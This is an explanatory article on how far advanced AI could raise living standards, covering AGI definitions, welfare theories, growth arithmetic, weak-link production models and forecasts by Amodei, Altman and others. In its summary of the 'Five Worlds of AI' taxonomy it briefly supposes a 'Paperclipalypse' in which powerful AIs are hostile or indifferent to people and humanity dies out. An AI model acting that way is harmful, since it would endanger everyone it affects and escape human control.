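# How good life could become after advanced AI, and what it would take

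## What would count as a modest gain, a golden age or a utopia

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could raise living standards by taking over work that people do now and by speeding up science and medicine. People who study the subject disagree widely about how much. Some economists expect incomes to keep growing at about their historical rate, or slightly faster. Some heads of AI companies expect great wealth and cures for most diseases within decades. Some philosophers doubt that a rich, healthy and free world would necessarily come close to the best future possible. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use "human-level AI", "abundance" and "utopia" to mean different things.

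### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially every cognitive task a person can do. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has defined it in nearly those words. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises his definition as not really general, because it takes humans as the measure and leaves out physical tasks such as moving about. Leaving out physical tasks matters for living standards because an AGI in this sense could design a house without being able to build one.

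Other definitions of AGI set different standards. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which Infobae's *¿La IA ya es de nivel humano?* (2026) contrasts with looser uses of the term. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard. There is also no agreed test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. People use "human-level AI" loosely to cover both a system that beats the median person on all ten and one that beats 99 percent of people on all ten, though the two would be very different.

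People use the term AGI loosely, and this has practical effects. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither named a definition or a test. Infobae distinguishes AI that does well-specified tasks under human supervision from AI that an employer could trust to work alone. Most forecasts of very fast growth assume the second kind.

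Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in all fields. A system's level of ability is separate from its generality. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser) compares a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. The word now has a second meaning in Washington. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order kept the existing legal definition. A US government document about Super Intelligence may therefore concern any software that makes predictions or recommendations.

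### Three accounts of welfare

Welfare is how well lives go for those who live them. Income and output can contribute to it, but a country can produce more while its people grow lonelier or sicker. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) compares philosophers' three main accounts of welfare. On hedonism, only pleasant and unpleasant experiences count. On preference-satisfactionism, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective list theories add goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty, which improve a life in their own right. At present the three accounts have similar practical implications, because money, health and education help on all of them. Their implications would differ for a civilisation that could design new kinds of minds. It could create beings in permanent bliss who understand nothing and have no friends. A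 hedonist might count this as a triumph, while an objective list theorist might think it lacked nearly everything of value. The choice between the accounts hardly affects a comparison of a modest gain with a golden age, but it could determine what counts as a utopia.

### The three outcomes

With modest gains, living standards rise at or slightly above the historical trend, and work, lifespan and politics stay recognisable. In a golden age, most people become several times richer within about a generation, and much healthier and safer. These are working definitions, since neither phrase has a fixed meaning in economics, and some futures will fall on the border. Because a golden age must benefit most people and make them safer, a tenfold rise in output that left the typical household no richer would not qualify, and neither would a rich world living under a constant threat of war.

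In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes something close to a golden age, with a century of scientific and social progress in the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use "eutopia" to mean a near-best future, one with at least 90 percent of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. Modest gains and a golden age are instead measured against the present. Because nobody knows how good the best feasible future would be, a golden age might have most of its value or only a small fraction of it.

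In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill suggests aiming for "viatopia", a halfway stage at which society is on course for a near-best future, whatever form that takes, because nobody can describe the best future with any confidence. He contrasts this with utopianism, which fixes on an ideal end-state and has a bad record, and with "protopianism", the futurist Kevin Kelly's word for solving the most urgent problems one at a time. A viatopia might have material abundance, very low risk of catastrophe and good ways of settling disputes, and it would keep many futures open. A golden age could fall short of viatopia if a rich and healthy society had permanently fixed its values and institutions on mistaken grounds.

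### What growth rates mean over 25 years

Income that grows at a rate *g* for *T* years ends up at (1 + *g*)^*T* times its starting level, so small differences in *g* lead to large differences in income over time. In constant prices, an income of $50,000 would grow in 25 years to about $82,000 at 2 percent a year, $118,000 at 3.5 percent, and more than $1.6 million at 15 percent.

| Growth of income per head | Years to double | Income after 25 years | Natural logarithm of the increase |
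|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent a year | 35 | 1.6 times | 0.50 |
| 3.5 percent a year | 20 | 2.4 times | 0.86 |
| 15 percent a year | 5 | 33 times | 3.5 |

Growth of 2 percent a year is close to the historical trend in rich countries. Davidson notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that income per head in the most advanced economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. Tripling income in 25 years takes growth of about 4.5 percent a year, and multiplying it by five takes 6.6 percent, so 3.5 percent would be impressive but short of a golden age. Amodei's essay describes a "dream scenario" in which developing countries grow by 20 percent a year, enough to multiply their output sixfold in a decade. Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30 percent a year in the world economy, which would double output in under three years.

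An extra $1,000 adds more to a poor person's welfare than to a rich person's. Economists often allow for this by assuming that each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare, so that going from $20,000 to $40,000 adds as much as going from $40,000 to $80,000. Welfare then rises with the logarithm of income, and the gain over *T* years of growth at rate *g* is *T* × ln(1 + *g*). Over 25 years, income rises about fifty times as much at 15 percent growth as at 2 percent, but welfare rises only about seven times as much. At 2 percent, it would take about 176 years to match the welfare gain from 25 years at 15 percent.

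The same assumption makes distribution matter more. Suppose a hundred people have equal incomes and their total income grows 33-fold. If they share the increase equally, the average welfare gain is 3.5. If one person takes the whole increase, that person's income rises about 3,200-fold, a welfare gain of roughly 8, and the other ninety-nine gain nothing. The average gain is then 0.08, about a sixth of what the hundred would get from ordinary 2 percent growth shared equally.

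The logarithm is a convenient assumption, and how well it fits happiness surveys is a separate question. It also leaves out health and safety, which are part of the definition of a golden age and which people cannot always buy.

### Keynes's forecast

The best-known earlier forecast of this kind is *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), by the British economist John Maynard Keynes. Writing during a depression, when many people thought progress had ended, he predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, assuming no important wars and no important increase in population. That requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 percent a year.

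Keynes divided human needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which they feel only because meeting them puts them above others. He thought that relative needs might have no limit, but that growth would soon satisfy absolute needs and people would then turn their energies to other things. Most would still want a little work, and he thought a 15-hour week would be enough. He looked forward to this with some dread, because people used to striving might not know what to do with their freedom. His distinction also casts doubt on using the logarithm of income to measure welfare. If only absolute needs mattered, welfare would level off at some income, and if relative needs dominated, a rise in everyone's income would largely cancel itself out. In either case, a 33-fold increase in income would raise welfare by less than the 3.5 units that the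 logarithm implies.

The income half of the forecast came true early. *The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021) puts British output per person in 2011 at 5.15 times its 1931 level. That is growth of 2.1 percent a year, and Britain grew more slowly than most rich countries. Avenir Suisse's *Keynes, AI and the Punch Clock* reports a sixfold rise for Switzerland since 1930. These gains came despite a world war and a roughly fourfold increase in world population.

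British men's working hours fell from about 2,500 a year in 1931 to 1,840 in 2011, still far more than the 780 that a 15-hour week implies. Crafts lists several reasons economists have offered: higher wages mean people give up more pay for each hour off, new goods create new wants, advertising changes tastes, and people spend to keep up with one another. Work also became more pleasant. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, cites the economist Robert Gordon's estimate that "disagreeable" jobs, mostly in farming, manual labour and domestic service, fell from 47 percent of US employment in 1910 to 3 percent in 2009.

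*Labor's Paradise Lost*, a 2012 Project Syndicate commentary, blames distribution instead, arguing that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s. This can hardly be the whole explanation. British men with higher education could probably best afford shorter hours, yet in the time diaries that Crafts uses, they went from doing less paid work per day than less educated men in 1974 to doing more in 2014.

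Counted over a whole life, men's time outside paid work has grown about as much as Keynes's forecast implied. Crafts calculates that a 20-year-old man in 1931 could expect about 169,000 waking hours outside paid work over the rest of his life, and one in 2011 about 268,000, an increase of 58 percent. Keynes gave no lifetime figure, but his 15-hour week, combined with the lifespans demographers expected in the 1930s, implies an increase of 53 percent. Most of the extra time came in retirement, whose expected length rose from 4.7 to 16.4 years. Some of it went into housework, as more married women took jobs, so leisure excluding housework rose by about 42 percent. People also needed savings for long retirements, which gave them a reason to keep working full weeks beforehand. The figures cover only men, and the amount of housework they did in 1931 is an educated guess. Still, they suggest that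 people took much of their new wealth as free time, mostly in retirement rather than through shorter working weeks.

### Five Worlds of AI

*Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, is an earlier attempt to sort the possible outcomes. It describes five extreme cases. In AI-Fizzle, AI raises productivity somewhat but then stops advancing, and it disappoints its early enthusiasts as nuclear power did. In Futurama, AI changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, remains a tool under human control and reduces poverty. AI-Dystopia has the same technology, but governments and companies use it for surveillance, and a tiny elite grows rich while many others lose their jobs. In Singularia, AIs improve themselves until they resemble a new species and, like benevolent gods, give people unlimited abundance. In Paperclipalypse, equally powerful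 AIs are hostile or indifferent to people, and humanity dies out.

Futurama roughly matches a golden age, and Singularia roughly matches something beyond it. A golden age has to arrive within about a generation, but Aaronson and Barak set no date for Futurama, and the industrial revolution took several generations to make most people richer. AI-Fizzle resembles modest gains, but modest gains could also follow if AI kept improving while other parts of the economy held output back. Singularia is not necessarily a eutopia. Its inhabitants would have everything they wanted, but on an objective list theory that values autonomy and achievement, a life under the care of benevolent machines might lack something important.

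The names also mix description with judgement. Aaronson and Barak concede that some people might call a future Futurama while others call the same future AI-Dystopia, just as people now disagree about whether modern capitalism is a success. When the physicist John Preskill asked where a world of cyborgs would belong, Aaronson replied that it depended on whether one regarded such a life as heaven, hell or neither. This makes forecasts hard to interpret. Forecasters answering Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) have given Futurama a 30 percent chance by 2050, AI-Dystopia 26 percent and Singularia 18 percent. Futurama and AI-Dystopia may be close because forecasters are uncertain about who will hold wealth and power, or only because they judge the same world differently.

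### The main views

Four views recur in the debate, and some of them are compatible. For example, someone can expect a golden age and still think it would fall far short of the best future.

| View | Expected outcome | Main questions in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Modest gains | Incomes grow at about 2 percent a year or slightly faster | Do tasks that AI cannot speed up hold back the rest of the economy? |
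| Golden age | Most people become several times richer, and much healthier and safer, within a generation | Can AI speed up medicine and physical production, and can people keep it safe? |
| Most people miss the gains | Output rises fast, but wages and political influence do not | Who will own the AI, and will governments spread the profits? |
| Abundance is not enough | A rich and free world may still fall far short of eutopia | How rare are near-best futures, and which account of welfare is right? |

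## The case for modest gains

Living standards could keep rising at about their usual pace even if AI continues to improve quickly. Producing almost anything takes many tasks, and making some of them very cheap helps little while others stay slow and expensive. New technologies also take decades to spread. Even electricity did not raise the long-run growth rate of the US economy.

### Growth since 1870

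US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, a period in which Americans adopted electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Income fell in the Great Depression and recovered during and after the Second World War, but the average growth rate hardly changed, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist's summary of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026). Several of these inventions also made research more productive by giving scientists better instruments, but long-run growth stayed the same. Jones thinks AI could well make growth faster than this, but that the tasks people still have to do will delay the large gains.

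Computers are the closest precedent for AI. A desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but workers are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. In Jones's example, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, points out that US productivity growth slowed sharply in the 1970s and has had only one burst since. During that burst, in the late 1990s and early 2000s, output per hour grew by about 3 percent a year.

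Growth of 2 percent may also have depended on a steady supply of great inventions. If so, AI could be the latest of them, and its main effect would be to keep growth from slowing. Jones, a Stanford economist who finished the article before going on leave in June 2026 to work for Anthropic, calls this view pessimistic but possible. The record is weaker evidence about AGI, because no earlier technology came close to it. Jones thinks growth could eventually pass 5 percent a year if AI takes over nearly everything that people still have to do.

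### Weak links

A weak link is an essential task that limits total output no matter how cheap the other tasks become. The standard example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings became brittle in the cold. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development on this idea in 1993. Individual jobs have weak links too. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more, because the job involves much more than reading scans.

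Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, turn the idea into a model of the US economy. Either people or machines can do each task, and a firm gives a task to machines once they do it more cheaply. Total output *Y* depends on the output of every task, *Yᵢ*, with a weight αᵢ for the task's importance:

*Y* = (Σ αᵢ *Yᵢ*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative and every task is essential. Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks and σ = 0.5. The exponent is then −1, and output is 1/(0.5/*Y₁* + 0.5/*Y₂*). If each task produces 1 unit, total output is 1. If *Y₁* rises tenfold, output rises to 1.8. If *Y₁* rises a thousandfold, output is just under 2, and no further increase in *Y₁* can take it past 2.

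The March 2026 draft by Jones and Tonetti uses σ = 0.3. They base this on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. These values are upper limits for σ, because firms replace workers partly by automating new tasks. They also note that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of US business income that goes to information technology has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent. If firms could easily replace other tasks with computing, they would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper. Both kinds of evidence come from a time when machines could do only some of what people do, so they are a less certain guide to what happens when machines can do most of it.

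### Making part of the economy infinitely productive

The formula also puts a ceiling on what AI could add by perfecting one part of the economy. Let *s* be the share of all spending that goes to the tasks in that part. In a competitive economy each task's share of spending equals αᵢ(*Yᵢ*/*Y*)^((σ − 1)/σ), and the shares add up to 1. If AI makes the output of some tasks infinite, their terms drop to zero, because infinity raised to a negative power is zero. The other terms still add up to 1 − *s*, so the new level of output, *Y′*, satisfies

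(*Y′*/*Y*)^((σ − 1)/σ) = 1 − *s*

and therefore

*Y′*/*Y* = (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2 percent of US output. With σ = 0.5, the exponent σ/(1 − σ) is 1, so unlimited free software would raise output by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2 percent. For cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti start from the two thirds of national income that goes to labour and suppose that half of it pays for tasks a remote worker could do at a computer, which makes *s* one third. With σ = 0.3, output rises by a factor of 1.5^0.43, or about 19 percent (18 in their draft).

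| Part of the economy that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2 percent) | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work (one third) | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half of the economy | 1.19 times | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95 percent of the economy | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

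Jones's published article seems to use an even lower elasticity. Conversable Economist reports his estimate that replacing all cognitive labour, this time counted as half of the economy's inputs, would raise output by 19 percent, which is what the formula gives for σ = 0.2. Spread over 25 years, that would raise annual growth by about 0.7 percentage points, from 2 percent to 2.7 percent, a welcome but clearly modest gain.

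The calculation understates the gain because it holds the output of all the other tasks fixed, as if the office workers whom AI replaced then did nothing. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, labour in those tasks would double. With σ = 0.3, the same production function then gives a gain of about 48 percent, or 1.6 points a year over 25 years. Many displaced office workers would be poor electricians or nurses, at least at first, so the true gain probably lies between the original estimate and 48 percent. Even 48 percent is far less than most people would expect from free and unlimited cognitive work.

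### Automation's part in past growth

To forecast with the model, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast firms had automated tasks in the past. No official statistics record this, so they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list at least a hundred essential tasks in each industry, such as engine assembly and exterior painting for cars. Each had to be a task that people could do in principle and that the industry already needed in 1950. ChatGPT then estimated how far firms had automated each task in each decade. The average automated share across all tasks in US private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. By these estimates, firms automated 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks in a typical year.

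Jones and Tonetti combined these estimates with official data on total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that more workers and capital cannot explain. It averaged 1.2 percent a year in private business between 1950 and 2023. They found that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. Switching a task to a machine brings no gain at first, because a firm switches when the machine and the worker cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves faster than a person would have. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth, even if machines had improved just as much.

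These results are fragile. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and automation may explain very little of past growth. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times. Their headline figure has also changed. In February 2026, they put automation's share of past growth at around half, according to a summary of their talk in Markus’ Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). The evidence that tasks are hard to substitute does not depend on ChatGPT, so the argument from weak links holds even if this history is wrong.

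### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of each year's output goes to research, which produces ideas that improve machines. The machines then take over more tasks in both production and research. This feedback speeds up growth, while weak links limit it.

In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of US private business since 1950. In the March 2026 draft, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than they would have been with constant 2 percent annual growth. Jones gave a figure of 15 percent in a talk that May, and an earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti gave 19 percent. With a 15 percent gain, people in 2060 would be about 2.5 times as rich as in 2020, compared with 2.2 times on the old trend. Growth would still be below 3 percent a year.

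The other simulation assumes that every machine in the economy improves as fast as computers have, so that machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people instead of 3.6. In the March draft, growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040. The May figure is 13 percent, with incomes in 2040 at 3.2 times the old trend. Unless some essential tasks always need a person, income in this simulation becomes infinite before 2060, which means the model no longer applies. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth of over 4 percent a year, about twice the actual trend. Its dates are therefore better read as years after all machines begin to improve like computers, which had not happened by 2020.

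The very long-run outcome depends on whether people remain essential to any task. If 3 percent of tasks always need a person, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which is 0.5 percent a year in the model. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. But if AI continues historical patterns, the two cases look the same for about 75 years. Jones expects the future to lie between his two simulations. He thinks AI will change life much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

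### Slow adoption

Firms may also take a long time to use AI, even for tasks that it can do, as the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate progress in AI methods, which can be fast, from the spread of AI through the economy, which depends on how quickly organisations, working habits and laws change. They expect that spread to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Jones borrows their phrase "normal technology" for the scenario in which AI is business as usual.

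Electric power in factories is the usual precedent for slow adoption. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) quotes the economic historian Paul David, who called the change "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". Jones cites the driverless car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after the US defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for such vehicles. AI software reaches offices over existing internet connections, so these precedents probably overstate the delay for office work. They fit hospitals, building sites and courts better, because a mistake there can injure someone or break the law.

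Slow adoption spreads a given gain over more years, but it does not make the gain smaller. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as its example of an invention that permanently raised output per hour but raised the growth rate only while people were adopting it. The paper contrasts the light bulb with technologies that raise growth for longer, and treats AI's effect on innovation as the crucial open question. If AI mainly helps people do existing work, it will raise the growth rate only during adoption, as the light bulb did.

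The best-known low estimate came from the economist Daron Acemoglu in 2024. His method, described in *谁想体验一把集体失业？* (梁, 2026), multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on them. For example, a 13 percent saving on 5 percent of the economy's tasks would raise productivity by 0.65 percent. Acemoglu's own result was 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs the same year and arrived at 0.7 points a year, about ten times as much. Both figures depend on 2024 judgements about which tasks AI could do and how much it would save. AI has improved a great deal since, so Acemoglu's number is now mainly of historical interest. His method still works for small improvements in a few tasks, but it was not meant for a technology that takes over most of them.

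### Objections

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) complains that there is nothing particularly "AI" about Jones and Tonetti's model, whose parts would have been familiar to an economist ten years ago. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks at once, but real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. They presumably did so throughout the 150 years of 2 percent growth, so this targeting is a reason to expect faster growth only if AI makes such research more successful. Coey thinks it might, by helping scientists find and combine earlier work and choose better experiments. The model also treats all ideas alike and cannot represent AI research that produces better AI, which is central to models of explosive growth.

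Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" as a third way of doing each task, alongside people and machines. A digital worker is mathematically the same as a machine, so adding one speeds up growth only if it can do bottleneck tasks that other machines cannot. His point about people and machines working together is harder to answer, because Jones and Tonetti assume that each task is done either by people or by machines. They also assume that people get better at their tasks by only 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose by introspection. An electrician or nurse with a good AI assistant might improve much faster. If so, the tasks that machines never take over would hold growth back less.

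The blog Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably still do for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor thinks general-purpose robots will arrive by about 2030, and that AI will then outdo people at whichever of these tasks growth depends on. Human labour would no longer be a weak link, and σ would hardly matter. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show such a change. In their own model, growth also explodes once machines can do everything, so the disagreement is mostly about when robots will arrive. The evidence for 2030 is thin. Bayesian Investor extrapolates from AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests to physical work. Robot software now learns much more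 generally than it did, but the robots themselves still need engineering, factories and testing. Energy, land and raw materials could also become the new weak links.

The economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's abilities are exploding, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. It would require fast automation across the whole economy, buyers who keep spending heavily on the goods that AI makes cheap, firms that invest enough to produce them, automated research, and no destructive cyberattacks. They have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. They find 4 to 5 percent more reasonable. That could still be fast enough for a golden age, since growth of 4.5 percent a year would triple incomes in 25 years.

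### What modest gains require

Gains will stay modest only if tasks are hard to substitute for one another and people or other slow-growing inputs still do a large part of the essential work in the 2040s. The second condition matters more as AI improves. Even with σ = 0.3, the formula gives a 3.6-fold rise in output if 95 percent of the economy becomes infinitely productive. If that happened within 25 years, average income would rise as much as it does in a golden age.

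The case for modest gains does not require AI progress to stop or any job to stay human forever. Modest gains would also need little new policy to share them. In the baseline simulation, where AI continues past patterns, the share of income that goes to owners of capital stays close to its present level for more than a century, so average wages keep up with output. Medicine could still progress quickly while output grows slowly. Conversable Economist suggests that better health could matter more for human well-being than any effect AI has on economic growth. If AI added decades to healthy life, the gains would not be modest, even if incomes grew by 2 percent a year.

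Society would also have to avoid large breakdowns, because weak links make failures reduce output much more than improvements raise it. In *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, Neely (2026) reports a comparison from the November 2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. A tenfold improvement in tasks worth 1 percent of the economy raises output by less than 1 percent, while a tenfold loss of productivity in the same tasks at first cuts output by 68 percent. The loss depends heavily on σ. The formula gives 68 percent for σ = 0.2 but only 39 percent for σ = 0.3. Neely also gives an example from the same month, when a newly installed router at one radio facility in Arkansas flooded the US aviation network with data and stopped flights from taking off across the country.

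## The case for a golden age within decades

The case for modest gains assumes that production will keep depending on people or other inputs that grow slowly. Optimists expect AI and robots to remove most of those limits within a few decades. Dario Amodei argues this for science and medicine, and several economists have worked out how output would grow if machines could replace labour altogether. Even a short period of very fast growth would raise incomes greatly, since at 30 percent a year they triple in a little over four years.

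### Powerful AI and the returns to intelligence

Amodei uses the term "powerful AI" instead of AGI. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, works alone on tasks for days or weeks, and can direct robots and laboratory equipment. Its owners could run millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Writing in October 2024, he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. By January 2026, AI was doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), though programming is only part of what he described.

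How much would such a system achieve? An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei asks what would run short in the same way if intelligence were plentiful, and he names five limits:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take time to grow, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
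- Some systems are too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow so fast that a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
- People slow things down through laws, habits and politics, sometimes for good reasons. Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fears held back nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

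Amodei expects AI to find ways around most of these limits over time. It could invent laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments, speed up the building of a larger accelerator, or help simplify clinical trials. He therefore rejects the idea that AI would transform the world within days, but also the idea that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. Jones also expects bottlenecks to delay the large gains, so the two disagree mainly about how long the delay will last.

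### The compressed 21st century

Amodei's main forecast is that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". Besides analysing data, the AI would run the whole research process, choosing experiments and telling laboratory robots or human assistants how to carry them out.

Amodei bases the tenfold speed-up on how biology has advanced. By his estimate, major discoveries come about once a year and together drive more than half of the field's progress. Most of them are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that talent is scarcer than equipment or luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another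 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes. Most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so many teams of AIs could pursue them at once. He doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in a year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes a minimum amount of time.

He admits that the tenfold figure is a guess, and the CRISPR example only partly supports it. Biologists did not show that CRISPR works as a bacterial immune system until 2007, and gene editing built on that work. Some of the 25 years therefore went into necessary earlier steps, which greater intelligence would have shortened but not removed.

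### What Amodei expects in five areas

| Area | What he expects 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and health | Reliable prevention or treatment of most diseases, and perhaps a doubling of lifespan | Experiments and clinical trials |
| Neuroscience and mental health | Cures for most mental illness, and better mood and focus for healthy people | The same, and public attitudes to embryo screening |
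| Economic development and poverty | About half of the health benefits reach even the poorest countries | Aid, less corruption, and people's willingness to accept new treatments |
| Peace and governance | Possibly a stronger position for democracy, and fairer courts and public services | Democracies keeping a lead in AI and using it well |
| Work and meaning | People find meaning in relationships and difficult projects, and most keep jobs for a while | Eventually, a new way of organising the economy |

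Amodei is most confident about inventing new treatments and less confident about anything that depends on institutions. He thinks market forces make the basic development of AI, and many of its benefits, close to inevitable. But he says it would be a moral failure for the rich world to take the benefits and leave poor countries behind, and he thinks preventing this will take great effort from AI companies, charities and governments.

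His hopes for poor countries are also the easiest to check. In his "dream scenario", output rises sixfold within a decade. If its population did not grow, sub-Saharan Africa would go from $2,000 a head, by his figure, to about $12,000, roughly China's present level. He adds that much of the rest of the developing world would overtake today's United States, which he puts at $75,000 a head. A sixfold rise would take only countries that already have more than about $12,000 a head past the US level. China would pass it, but India would remain far below.

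He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy. Better surveillance and propaganda could help dictators, and he thinks liberal democracy may not even be likely to triumph. He proposes an "entente" of democracies that would secure the supply of advanced chips, keep them from adversaries, build military superiority, and share AI's benefits with countries that joined its side. The good outcome he describes depends on governments carrying out this plan.

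He is similarly cautious about work. As long as AI can do only 90 percent of a job, he expects people to become more productive by doing the other 10 percent, and nearly everyone to stay employed. In the long run he expects AI to become so cheap and capable that this stops being true. He thinks a universal basic income might then be a small part of the answer, but that nobody has worked out the rest.

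Amodei gives no growth forecast for rich countries. A century of medical progress in a decade would make people there much healthier, but that alone would not make them several times richer.

### Altman, Hassabis and Musk on abundance

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, makes a more economic argument. In his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he predicted that AI would sharply lower the cost of goods and services by making the labour behind them cheaper. He proposed taxing large companies and private land and giving every adult American a share of the proceeds. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he expected intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, as robots built more robots and data centres. He does not estimate how fast robots could multiply, or explain how abundant intelligence would lower the price of things in fixed supply, such as land in a popular city.

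Demis Hassabis expects science to bring what he calls "radical abundance". In interviews in 2025, he compared AI to an industrial revolution ten times as large and ten times as fast, and he hopes it will help find new sources of cheap, clean energy. Putting a scientific breakthrough to use would still require building power stations and factories, and he considers how to share the gains fairly a political question.

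Elon Musk makes the broadest promise. At the White House on 29 September 2026, he predicted an "age of abundance" in which robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care than he can get today. People would receive a "universal high income", well above the minimum that a universal basic income usually guarantees. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, points out that nobody has yet demonstrated the technology, economics or means of distribution for this at such a scale. Musk also compared the changes he expects in work to the disappearance of human "computers", the clerks who once did calculations by hand. Those clerks could move to other jobs, but if robots could do nearly every job, people would need another way to get a share of what the robots produce. Musk does not explain who would pay the high income or why the robots' owners would agree to it.

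### Building a workforce

Companies can build machines but not workers, which is one reason rich economies grow slowly. In a standard model where capital earns a third of national income, doubling a country's machines while its workforce and technology stay the same raises output by only about 26 percent, because the same number of people have to run twice as many machines.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, which they revised in 2025, review models in which machines can do the workers' jobs too. Building more capital then also means building more labour, so doubling the capital stock doubles output. Let *K* be the capital stock, *q* the output that each unit of capital produces in a year, *s* the share of output that people save and invest, and *d* the share of capital that wears out. The economy gains *sqK* of new capital each year and loses *dK*,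 so both capital and output grow at the rate

*g* = *sq* − *d*.

The economy grows 30 percent a year if people save half of output, each dollar of capital produces 70 cents of output a year, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year (0.5 × 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.30). Once the machines exist, this growth needs no new inventions.

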